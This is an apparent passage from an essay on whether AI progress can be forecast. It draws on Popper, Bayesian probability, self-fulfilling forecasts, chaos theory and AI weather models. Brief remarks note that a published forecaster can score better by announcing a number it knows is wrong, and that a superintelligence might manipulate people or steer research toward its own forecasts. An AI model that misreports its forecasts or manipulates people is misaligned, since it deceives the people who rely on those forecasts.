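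Masrani also offered a proof that predictions about people are not all bound to be wrong. If they were, anyone could reverse one and be right. The proof works at least for yes-or-no questions, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would also be right some of the time. Masrani grants that the proof does not show which predictions will succeed. The landlord example is better evidence because we have a good reason to expect that particular outcome.

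Masrani illustrated Popper's limit with two forecasts by Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina in 2023. Milei forecast how high inflation would go if the government lifted its currency controls and certain other conditions held. Masrani considered this legitimate, since people could check whether the conditions were met and whether the forecast came true. Milei also forecast an economic singularity, an age of radical abundance, but gave no date. Masrani classed this as a forecast of the course of history, which Popper's argument rules out.

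Deutsch is warier of dates than Masrani is. He told Walker that if he had written that humans will solve the problem of ageing within a given number of years, that would have been a prophecy and a mistake. Masrani wants forecasts that people can test, which a date makes easier. Deutsch wants forecasts to follow from an explanation, and those with dates often don't. "AI will match the best mathematicians by 2030" is easy to test, but it meets Deutsch's standard only if the forecaster can explain why 2030 and not 2050.

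Deutsch does accept some forecasts of the course of history, even roughly dated ones. Andrei Amalrik's book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* argued that it would not, and Deutsch praised it for explaining why the system could not last. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. If an explanation can justify that forecast, it is not obvious why one could never justify a forecast about AI.

Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher much more sympathetic to Marx, raised a different objection to the argument when he reviewed Popper's book in Partisan Review (1959). He agreed that knowledge has shaped history, but only when society accepted it, which happened when society needed it and was able to use it. Those needs and abilities are visible as trends, and Marcuse thought that historical prediction had never done more than project trends. This is a good reply about adoption, since a forecaster may be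 able to say which industries would use a cheap robot without knowing how to make one. It is less convincing about the discovery itself, because many things that people badly needed, such as a cure for plague, took centuries to arrive.

There is some evidence that the timing of discoveries depends on general conditions, as Marcuse's view suggests. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus and natural selection, that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of each other. When several people reach the same idea at about the same time, its date probably does not depend on the luck of one genius. But the list leaves out discoveries that only one person made, so it cannot show how common such coincidences are.

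### Whether an unmade discovery has a probability

Deutsch thinks it is usually a mistake to give a discovery a probability when we cannot say what it will be or exactly when it will come. Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Deutsch answered that we should "absolutely not" estimate such risks this way. He made an exception for probabilities that come from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they understand how those rocks move. For objects from outside the solar system, he said, nobody knows the chance and there is no way to estimate it. Forecasts that depend on future knowledge are worse still, since no known process generates the outcomes.

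Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which they revise as evidence comes in, so they do not accept that a probability needs such a process behind it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this view in the 1920s and 1930s. They held that a probability measures how strongly a person expects an event, as shown by the bets that person would accept. Someone who had to decide in 1939 whether to fund research on an atomic bomb was already betting, whatever they thought about probability. Refusing made sense only if the chance of success was low compared with what was at stake. Bayesians would say it is better to state that chance openly so that others can criticise it.

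Some of Deutsch's objections are compatible with this. He accepts Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, and told Walker that he knew of no objection to Bayesian decision theory. But he objects to the idea that science works by raising our confidence in theories as evidence for them accumulates.

Walker raised a more awkward problem for the Bayesian side. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped found Bayesian decision theory, thought it made sense only in "small worlds", where people can consider every possibility before they act. In a "large world", they have to deal with some possibilities as they arise. A forecaster who wants to assign probabilities to everything AI researchers might discover is in a large world, because a list of possible discoveries cannot include ideas that nobody has had.

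The forecaster can reduce the number of possibilities to consider by asking a coarser question. "Will anyone solve this problem by 2040?" has only two answers, and they cover every possibility, including solutions that nobody can imagine today. A forecaster in 1900 who could not have foreseen nuclear power could still have given a one-in-three chance of a major new energy source by 1960. Deutsch would ask where the one in three came from. The forecaster could point to the previous century, when people had learned to generate electricity and run engines on oil. That is weak evidence, and someone else might have looked at the same history and said one in ten.

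Scoring can partly settle whether probabilities like these are informative. If a forecaster gives probabilities for hundreds of such questions and gets a clearly better Brier score than someone who only repeats the base rate, the probabilities contain information, even if nobody can explain where it comes from. Deutsch would probably still object, because he rejects inferring future success from past success. He would have a point if the conditions behind the success changed. A forecaster whose record comes from years when people did all the research may do much worse once machines do most of it. A probability backed by an explanation is more trustworthy in a new situation, because one can check whether the explanation still applies. But when people have to make decisions and nobody has an explanation, a forecaster with a good record is still a better guide than one with a bad record or none.

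Deutsch and Bayesians could both accept that the thief has a one-half chance of opening the lock within five hours, because the number of combinations and the speed of the search explain that figure. They disagree about the many research problems where nobody can count the possible approaches. If a forecaster could learn roughly how many approaches remain and how fast researchers are trying them, an unexplained guess would start to become the kind of probability that Deutsch allows.

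### Forecasting as research

Popper said that "we" cannot anticipate what we shall know only tomorrow, and by "we" he meant humanity as a whole. Predicting a discovery is contradictory only when the forecaster and the discoverer share the same knowledge. A chemistry teacher can predict what a class will discover in next week's experiment, because the result is new only to the class. A superintelligence might likewise know things that human researchers have yet to discover. If it had already worked out how to build a better AI system, it could describe in detail what they would find in five years.

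To foresee the content of a new idea, a superintelligence would have to make the discovery itself, because no quicker method of forecasting skips the research. Whether the result counts as a forecast is partly a matter of definition. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2025) discusses a similar case, the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of housing. Households of two types live on a grid, and each moves only if too many of its neighbours, say more than 70%, belong to the other type. Although these preferences are mild, the grid ends up divided into separate neighbourhoods. Nobody can deduce the final pattern from the rules without running the model step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau suggested that some people would not call this prediction. Lohse replies that a computer can run the steps much faster than real households move, so the answer arrives before the event,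 which is what people want from a prediction.

The same reply applies when a superintelligence does in a week the research that would take people five years, as AI systems have begun to do with some open problems in mathematics. Its discovery is also a forecast of what people would have found, and the forecast is accurate only to the extent that they would have found the same thing. Everyone who correctly answers whether a theorem is true gets the same answer, but there may be many good ways to build a better AI system, and the superintelligence might find one that no human team would have reached.

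Like the Stone Age forecaster, a superintelligence cannot describe an idea it has not had. It could still know that a solution exists, as Nash did with Hex, or prove that no method will ever beat a certain limit. It could estimate how long a search will take if it knows roughly how much there is to search. It could also list the ideas it has had but not yet tested. Suppose it has 200 designs for its successor, and the only reliable way to compare them is to train each one for three months. It can describe all 200 in full and say which it thinks most promising, but it must wait three months to know which is best. A shorter test that gave the same ranking would bring the forecast and the discovery forward by the same amount.

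How far ahead a superintelligence could forecast the content of discoveries would therefore depend on what was holding progress up. If progress was waiting on new ideas, it could hardly see ahead at all, because it could use each idea as soon as it had it. It could see much further ahead when the ideas already existed and the factories still had to be built. By 1941 physicists knew in outline how an atomic bomb would work, but producing the material took four more years. Similarly, a superintelligence that designed a new computer chip in a week might know in detail what the best chips would look like three years later, when the factory to make them was running, unless it thought of a better design in the meantime.

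## Forecasts that include the forecaster

A forecaster whose research drives AI progress, or whose forecasts other people act on, is part of what it is trying to predict. More data and intelligence cannot always remove the errors this causes, even in the deterministic world Laplace imagined.

### A machine that defies its forecaster

Suppose a box has a green bulb and a red bulb, exactly one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 the forecaster must press a green or a red button to show which bulb it expects to light. Pressing either button makes the bulb of the other color light. Every forecast is therefore wrong, even if the forecaster knows all the laws of physics and exactly how the box works. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because the box is deterministic and so ought to be predictable. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the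 Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that a faster computer would not help, because the forecast always reaches the box before the bulb lights.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that the box is perfectly predictable and that the rules of the game cause the trouble. Anyone who sees which button the forecaster presses can say which bulb will light. He imagines an empty square on paper. Someone has to predict whether it will be empty or filled in a few seconds, but may answer "empty" only by filling it in and "filled" only by leaving it alone. The task is impossible, but not because the square behaves mysteriously. According to Syrakos, the paradox shows only that a forecaster cannot make a correct prediction while acting to make it false.

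Syrakos seems right about determinism, but the practical limit remains for any forecaster that has to announce its forecasts to someone who wants to prove them wrong. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that keeping the forecasts secret would sometimes fail too. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) imagines a person who wants above all to do something unpredicted, and who has the forecaster's information and enough computing power to use it. This person can work out the secret forecast and then do something else. A forecaster who realises this has no basis for any forecast.

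Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work out what the other person will do, including that person's attempt to work out the forecast, so each calculation gets longer as the other does. If the forecaster can calculate enough to finish first, the other person runs out of time and the forecast can be right. If it cannot finish, it has to guess. So any forecaster might meet someone it could not predict, but a more powerful forecaster might predict that person. A superintelligence that kept its forecast secret could probably predict a stubborn human, though perhaps not another superintelligence of equal power.

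Vaguer forecasts are more likely to be right. If someone avoids prediction by choosing at random among ten options, a forecaster who names one option will be right 10% of the time, while a forecaster who secretly rules out one option will be right 90% of the time but will have said much less.

### Why a machine cannot fully predict itself

Popper meant his proof about self-prediction to show that no scientist or calculating machine "can possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results", as naimisha_forest quotes him. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* traces the argument to papers that Popper published in 1950. Popper derived it from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. A calculating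 machine also follows mechanical rules, and there are similarly some questions about its own future answers that it cannot answer correctly. The simplest is "Will you answer no to this question?" Answering yes is wrong because the machine did not answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did.

That question is artificial, but Syrakos, who otherwise defends predictability, has an argument that does not need one. Suppose a computer could predict its own complete state, including every bit of memory, at twice the speed of real time. After 5 seconds it would have a description of its state at 10 seconds. But at 10 seconds its memory will contain its predicted state at 20 seconds, so the description must contain that too. The state at 20 seconds in turn contains the state at 40 seconds, and so on without end. Five seconds of calculation would therefore reveal the computer's entire future,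 which Syrakos considers impossible unless the computer is idle.

A program can still predict some of its own behaviour when that behaviour follows a simple rule. For example, a program that adds 1 to a counter every second can correctly predict that the counter will be 3,600 higher in an hour.

Takács adapts a thought experiment by the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, in which a man called Peter reads a perfect calculation of his next decision. Reading it changes the state of his brain, so the calculation is immediately out of date. But the forecast may still be right, and it fails only if reading it changes his mind. If the forecast is that Peter will order coffee, and he wanted coffee anyway, he can still order it.

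Ismael adds that a forecaster inside the universe cannot be certain what will happen next, even if it knows everything that has happened nearby. Something unknown may be approaching from further away, and no signal can travel faster than light to warn of it. Laplace's intelligence therefore could not predict everything if it were part of the world it was predicting. This limit hardly matters for forecasting AI progress, since light can travel halfway round the Earth in less than a tenth of a second.

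### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

People change their plans when they hear a forecast, so publishing one can cause or prevent the predicted outcome. A warning that a bank will fail can be self-fulfilling if customers rush to withdraw their money. Scriven's example of a self-defeating forecast is the pollster George Gallup's announcement that Thomas Dewey would win the 1948 US presidential election, which Dewey lost.

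Two papers proved in 1954 that a forecaster can often account for such reactions, even though each revised forecast would cause another. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt mainly with prices, while the paper by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon dealt with election polls.

To see how this works, suppose that an AI breakthrough has a 60% chance of happening this year if nobody expects it. When a trusted forecaster announces a probability p, governments respond by restricting research, and the true chance falls to 0.6 − 0.4p. If the forecaster announces 0.6, the true chance drops to 0.36. If the forecaster then announces 0.36, governments relax a little and the true chance rises to 0.456. The forecaster can skip this chase by looking for a number that stays correct after people have reacted to it:

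p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.6 and p ≈ 0.43.

When the forecaster announces 43%, the reactions bring the true chance to 43%.

A graph shows why such a number exists in many other cases. The horizontal axis is the announced probability, the vertical axis is the resulting true chance, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the true chance cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the true chance cannot be above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, at what mathematicians call a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this idea to forecasts of many quantities at once.

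Knowing that a fixed point exists is much easier than finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know how everyone will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If governments in the example react only half as strongly, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.2p and the correct announcement is 50%. A superintelligence might judge people's reactions better than human forecasters do. But each success would make people trust it more and react more strongly, so it would have to keep updating its estimate of its own influence.

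Some situations have more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers in a bank run are trackers. If investors will fund a new kind of AI only when they expect other investors to, a trusted forecaster may be right whether they announce that it will be funded or that it won't, and they would influence research as well as predict it. Palacio-Vera finds that among trackers a fully believed public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast was possible.

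Announcing a forecast also weakens the Brier score's incentive to be honest. In the example with governments, announcing the correct 0.43 gives an expected score of about 0.2449. Announcing 0.444 lowers the true chance to 0.422 and gives a slightly better score, about 0.2444. The gain is tiny here, but the forecaster gets it by announcing a number it knows is wrong.

### When reactions jump

If a small change in a published forecast causes a sudden change in behaviour, there may be no forecast that comes true. Scriven made this objection to Simon's result. Suppose that 52% of voters intend to support a candidate, but 5% of all voters are supporters who will switch if a forecast shows her winning. She gets 47% if the forecast is above 50% and 52% if it is 50% or less, so no forecast of her vote share can be right. Scriven thought such jumps plausible because the forecast winner changes at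 50%.

The same thing can happen in markets. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

AI policy could easily contain jumps, since laws often use thresholds. A government might pause all large AI projects whenever its official forecaster puts the chance of a dangerous breakthrough at 50% or more. If the true chance is 60% without a pause and 10% with one, every forecast is wrong. An announcement of 49% is only 11 percentage points too low, while one of 60% is 50 points too high. The government could restore a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after it is announced, by tightening restrictions gradually as the forecast rises.

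Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate social forecasts are always possible, no matter how they affect events. This does not contradict Scriven, because accuracy here means that, over many forecasts, a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the forecasts from the outcomes. If the government faced a long series of similar decisions, its forecaster could announce 49% four times in five and 50% the rest of the time. Breakthroughs would then happen in half of the cases, very close to the average forecast. But this record would be a poor guide to any single forecast, since announcing 49% makes the true chance 60% and announcing 50% makes it 10%.

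### Rival forecasters

Two forecasters that try to predict each other cannot both always succeed. The physicist David Wolpert proved this in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) for "inference devices", his term for anything that answers yes or no to a question people put to it, whether by prediction, observation or memory. He assumed nothing about the laws of physics or the amount of computing available.

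The main idea can be shown with two questions: device A is asked whether B will answer yes, and device B is asked whether A will answer no. If A answers yes and is right, B also answers yes, which wrongly predicts that A will answer no. If A answers no and is right, B also answers no, which wrongly predicts that A will not answer no. Whatever the two devices answer, exactly one of them is right. Scriven had similarly argued that at most one god could be omniscient.

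Wolpert's result guarantees that one of the devices will be unable to answer some questions correctly, but it does not show that such questions are common or important. Two superintelligences could both correctly forecast next week's weather. They are most likely to run into such questions when they compete. Suppose that one AI company wants to release its new model in the same month as its rival's, to draw attention away from it, and the rival wants to avoid this. Each can choose March or April. If the rival settles on March and the first company's forecaster discovers this, the first company will choose March too, so the rival would rather have chosen April. This cycle ends only if both companies choose at random. The correct forecast that the releases will coincide is then 50%, and greater intelligence cannot improve on it, although anyone can predict that both models will be out by the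 end of April.

### Processes without a shortcut

Some predictions are impossible only because they would take too long. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Takács defends the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who considers this theorem the real source of the paradox of predictability. Syrakos disagrees. Turing's theorem concerns what a program will do given unlimited time, whereas anyone with a big enough computer can find out what a program does in its first trillion steps by running them. Forecasts of AI usually have a deadline, such as 2030, so the more relevant problem for them is whether the calculation can finish before the event.

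Some processes have a shortcut that makes their result easy to predict. For example, we can work out that a million days after a Monday is a Tuesday without counting through the days, because dividing a million by seven leaves a remainder of one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that predicting its result takes about as much computation as running it.

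One of Wolfram's main candidates for a process with no shortcut is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts with one black cell in a row of white cells, and a simple rule produces each new row from the row above. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell below it takes the opposite colour to the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes that neighbour's colour. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and Wolfram could find no regular pattern in it. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for working out the colour of a distant cell in that column. Failure to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that none exists, so a superintelligence might find one where people have failed.

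Irreducibility means that a prediction can't skip steps, but an outsider with a faster computer can run those steps in less time and get the answer first, as with Schelling's housing model.

### When the forecaster does the research

A superintelligence that only watched human AI researchers could avoid most of these problems. It could keep its forecasts secret, so that nobody reacted to them, and it could use spare computing power to model the researchers in as much detail as its data allowed.

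A superintelligence would have no such spare capacity for an exact forecast of its own research. Suppose a project needs 100 units of computing and the superintelligence has 10 units a day. If it uses everything on the project, it finishes in 10 days. If it instead gives half its computing to an exact simulation of the project, and the project has no shortcut, both finish on day 20. The forecast comes no earlier than the result and has delayed the project by 10 days.

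Rough forecasts take far less computation. Someone who has done hundreds of crosswords can predict that the next one will take about 20 minutes without knowing any of the answers. A superintelligence could likewise base forecasts on how long its earlier problems took, or on small experiments run before large ones. Averages can be simple even when the details are not. Nobody can follow every molecule in a tank of gas, but the pressure still rises predictably when the gas gets hotter.

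The superintelligence would also react to its own forecasts. Suppose it expects one approach to take 10 months and another to take 12. It might move computers from the slower approach to the faster one, which would make both forecasts wrong. This is a milder problem than the box with two bulbs, because the superintelligence is not trying to defeat its own forecasts. It can work out the timetable for each way of dividing its computers, choose a division, and keep to it unless something unexpected happens.

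Rough forecasts are least reliable when a small detail decides a large outcome. Syrakos notes that a single bit of memory can determine which instructions a computer follows next. If AI progress over some period depended on whether one unlikely idea worked, the superintelligence's average speed on earlier problems would be little help in predicting the result.

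## How far better measurement extends a forecast in a chaotic world

A system is chaotic if it follows exact rules, yet two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Laplace's intelligence could still predict such a system because it would know the starting point exactly. Every real forecaster has to measure the starting point, and chaos magnifies the error in the measurement.

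### Errors that multiply

Errors in a chaotic system grow like a debt with compound interest. If the first measurement is off by δ₀ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after a time t is about δ₀e^(λt). Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast reaches that error when

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

This time is the forecast horizon if we set Δ to the error from always guessing the long-run average. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the horizon.

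*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from an AI conference, illustrates this with a simple rule: square the last number and subtract 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the next values are −1.65 and 0.8225, and the sequence keeps jumping between −2 and 2 without ever repeating. Suppose the numbers are positions in metres, and someone measures the first one with an error of an ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre. Their forecast stays good for 49 steps. If they measure a million times more accurately, it stays good for 74. The millionfold improvement adds only 25 steps, which means errors grow by about three-quarters at each step.

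The paper then supposes a measurement as fine as the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which it treats as the smallest measurable length. The horizon is then 3.14 times as long as with an error of an ångström. In an example of the three-body problem, in which three objects pull on each other by gravity, the horizon grows 5.6-fold, from about half an hour to just under three hours.

The physics review *Predictability* calls the formula "too naive" for real systems because λ is only an average. Errors grow faster at some times than at others, and large errors may grow differently from tiny ones.

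Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked out a case where physics limits the forecast much sooner than the Planck length would. A pinball bounces between three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, that stand 5 cm apart. Each bounce off a curved edge multiplies the error in the ball's position by at least five. An error the size of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is too large to tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much better forecast, because fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain. By the same arithmetic, someone who measured to a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces, so measuring ten thousand times more finely only doubles the number of bounces they can predict.

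### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to predict. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reported that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics and polar regions were useful up to about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress has been steady because computer power grew exponentially, while each extra day of forecast makes the problem exponentially harder.

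To find out how much further forecasts could improve, Zhang and colleagues ran the main model of the European weather centre ECMWF in groups of ten, from six starting dates. The runs in each group began with slightly different weather. When the differences were as large as the uncertainty in real measurements, it took 10 to 12 days for the runs to become as unlike each other as they could get. When the differences were a tenth as large, it took 14 to 15 days. In these runs, measuring the weather ten times more accurately therefore extended the forecast by three to five days.

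Improving the measurements further would add perhaps only hours or minutes. This is worse than the simple formula predicts, because small weather systems such as thunderstorms generate errors very quickly and pass them on to larger ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this with an equation for the error ε, as a share of its maximum. While the error is small, the equation is approximately

dε/dt = αε + β.

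The term αε is compound growth, as before. The term β stands for errors that keep arriving from smaller scales, even if the forecaster started with none. Solving for the horizon gives

t ≈ (1/α) ln[(αΔ + β)/(αε₀ + β)].

If β is zero, this is the earlier formula, and ever better measurement can extend the forecast without limit. If β is above zero, the horizon is finite even when the initial error ε₀ is zero. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, in the strict sense Edward Lorenz described in 1969.

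The limit also depends on the size of the feature being forecast. Errors overwhelm forecasts of features smaller than 200 km in less than three days, and forecasts of features smaller than 1,000 km in less than ten days. All these figures come from comparing a model with itself, so a model in which errors grew differently would give different limits.

### Testing the limit with AI weather models

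AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim used one such model, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting weather until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to what had actually happened. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they cut the forecast error at ten days by an average of 86%. In 61 cases that the researchers tuned over a longer period, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. If nothing could be forecast beyond two weeks, no starting point should have worked this well.

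Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the tuning used the weather that followed. The adjusted starting points might also have worked by cancelling out GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim fed them into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day.

A follow-up study cast further doubt on the 33-day result. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting weather. Over 36 starting dates, this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting weather. Since either adjustment removes most of the error, the success of adjusting the starting weather is poor evidence that bad measurements caused it. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less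 sure that their earlier result shows a longer forecasting limit.

AI weather models may be the wrong tool for this question because they lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast changes. Pangu-Weather has versions that move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the one-hour version, the growth of tiny errors was much closer to that in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four newer models, which give a range of possible outcomes, also miss the fast early growth of small errors. Two weeks is still the best estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be forecast, though that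 estimate rests mostly on physics-based models.

AI models did overturn a different supposed limit. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. Current models forecast well with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today, but neural networks learn general patterns of how weather changes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that leaving out small details also helped, because the models learn the average effect of those details without the errors that come from including them. So even if one method needs an impossible amount of data, that is weak evidence about what other methods can do.

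Some forecasts are possible beyond two weeks if they are vague enough. ECMWF runs a contest in which teams assign probabilities to five ranges each of temperature, pressure and rainfall, three and four weeks ahead. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, report that 42 teams took part in the first six months. Five models beat the historical averages at both three and four weeks in the first three months, and seven did in the next three. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Its forecasts were about as good overall as ECMWF's physics-based ones, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

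### Superintelligence, averages and steering

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. They suspect the argument applies to people as well as weather. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, from molecules to societies. If some of what people do is chaotic, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate them precisely over long periods.

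Heninger and Johnson accept that some things remain predictable despite chaos. In simple chaotic systems, averages and ranges can be forecast long after individual events cannot. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. In the squaring example, even someone who measures carelessly can be certain that the thousandth number will lie between −2 and 2.

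In some systems, even averages are unpredictable, either because they drift chaotically or because a small difference at the start can decide which of several long-run patterns the system settles into. For example, if a planet could settle into either a frozen or a mild climate, a forecaster who could not tell which would not know its average temperature. Forecasters can also get predictable averages wrong. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year and found that some produced absurd values, drifted away from realistic weather or failed to reproduce the seasons.

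Critics reply that an intelligent agent can steer a chaotic system instead of just watching it. Heninger concluded from his pinball calculation that chaos limits how skilled a player can be, but he also noted that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter on the version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. Another commenter argues that chaotic systems are easy to control for the same reason they are hard to predict: small pushes have large effects. Speed can also make up for poor foresight. The controllers that hold the hot gas in a fusion reactor are fairly simple, but they react before its motion becomes uncontrollable.

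In the squaring example, if one number is about −0.966, the next is the same, because (−0.966)² − 1.9 ≈ −0.966. This balance is unstable. An error of 0.001 nearly doubles at the next step and, if left uncorrected, would ruin the forecast within about a dozen steps. But if someone measures the number to within 0.001 after every step and pushes it back to −0.966, it never strays by more than about 0.002. They can forecast the sequence for as long as they keep pushing, even though their measurement is ten million times cruder than an ångström.

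Steering a chaotic system takes "ongoing intervention", as a commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay put it, and the forecast fails soon after the steering stops. Other people may also be steering in a different direction. Steering is still a good reply to the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence weak, because a superintelligence that ran most AI research could make some of its forecasts come true by keeping the work on schedule. It does not extend the forecast horizon for a superintelligence that only observes.

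### Whether limited foresight means limited intelligence

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* draws a much broader conclusion from chaos. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it, and argues that superintelligent machines "may only be marginally better" than people at this.

The paper also supports this with a chess experiment. Stockfish chose moves in 100 positions from the middle of games, searching anywhere from a few positions to billions. A move counted as good if it was among the best three found by a search of about 17 billion positions. A search of about 8 million positions found a good move as often as a search of a billion. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

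But 5% matters a lot in chess. By the paper's estimate, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games. If each doubling of search gave a program a 65% score against its previous version, the standard rating formula would give it a 99.8% score against the original after ten doublings. Counting any of the best three moves as good also hides some of the difference between a strong player and a very strong one.

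*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that arguments of this kind would also show that human intelligence is of little use, since people live in the same chaotic world. The important question is how much predictable structure people have not yet found, and chaos theory does not answer it.

AI weather models support half of the paper's case. According to Chen and colleagues, they have beaten the best physics-based models on forecasts up to 10 days ahead while running 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. They have barely extended the forecast horizon, as the paper would have predicted. But the added speed is very useful for planning, because a planner can compare thousands of possibilities in the time one used to take.

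Chaos is also irrelevant to many uses of intelligence. A proof does not become less certain with time, and by 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. AI Impacts, answering a similar argument, notes that people are bad at many tasks that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic ones. The paper is right that vastly more intelligence may add little to the forecast horizon of a chaotic system, but it wrongly treats that horizon as a measure of intelligence in general.

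### Is AI progress like the weather or the climate?

Nobody has shown that AI progress is chaotic in the technical sense, or measured how fast small errors grow in forecasts of it. So we cannot use the formula to calculate how many years ahead a superintelligence could forecast AI progress. But some parts of AI progress resemble the weather on a given day, and others resemble the climate.

A failed training run, an illness or a chance conversation can change who has an idea, which lab uses it first and which week a new model comes out, much as small disturbances can change the weather. A superintelligence with good access to a company's plans and test results might closely predict the date of the company's next release. It would probably do much worse at predicting which company will lead the field in fifteen years, because so many small events could affect the outcome.

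Totals and averages are more like climate than weather. The world's stock of computing power, the money spent on AI and the average score of leading models on a wide range of tests all combine the work of many people, so they hardly change if one team loses a month. Suppose ten labs are independently looking for the same improvement, and each has a 20% chance of finding it in any given year. A guess about which lab will find it first will be right one time in ten, but the chance that at least one lab finds it is 89% within a year and 99.9% within three.

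This calculation assumes that the labs succeed or fail independently. If they all need the same missing idea, or all buy chips from the same factory, one event can delay them all, and the total becomes as unpredictable as that event. The date when AI reaches a particular ability is therefore more predictable, like climate, if many small improvements lead there by different routes than if everything depends on one unlikely insight, which makes it more like weather.

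Climate forecasts are conditional, like the economic forecasts that Popper accepted. Scientists predict how much the world will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide, and leave open how much people will emit. Similarly, a forecaster might know what AI would achieve with a given amount of money and computing power without knowing whether a war or a financial crisis will cut off the supply. Turchin, who looks for mathematical patterns in history, argues in *Human Unpredictability Is Overrated* that long-range forecasts of societies fail because of chaos, not because individual people are unpredictable. If he is right, adding up many people's decisions will not always make the total predictable.

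Both of Heninger and Johnson's exceptions could apply to AI. Governments might race each other or jointly restrict research, and a small event could decide which. The averages might also change once AI systems do most of the research. Climate scientists can forecast a world warmer than any they have measured because they understand how carbon dioxide traps heat. A superintelligence that understood equally well how computing power and research make AI more capable could forecast AI progress under new conditions. People have no such theory, so they have to hope that past trends continue.

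## How well technology trends extrapolate

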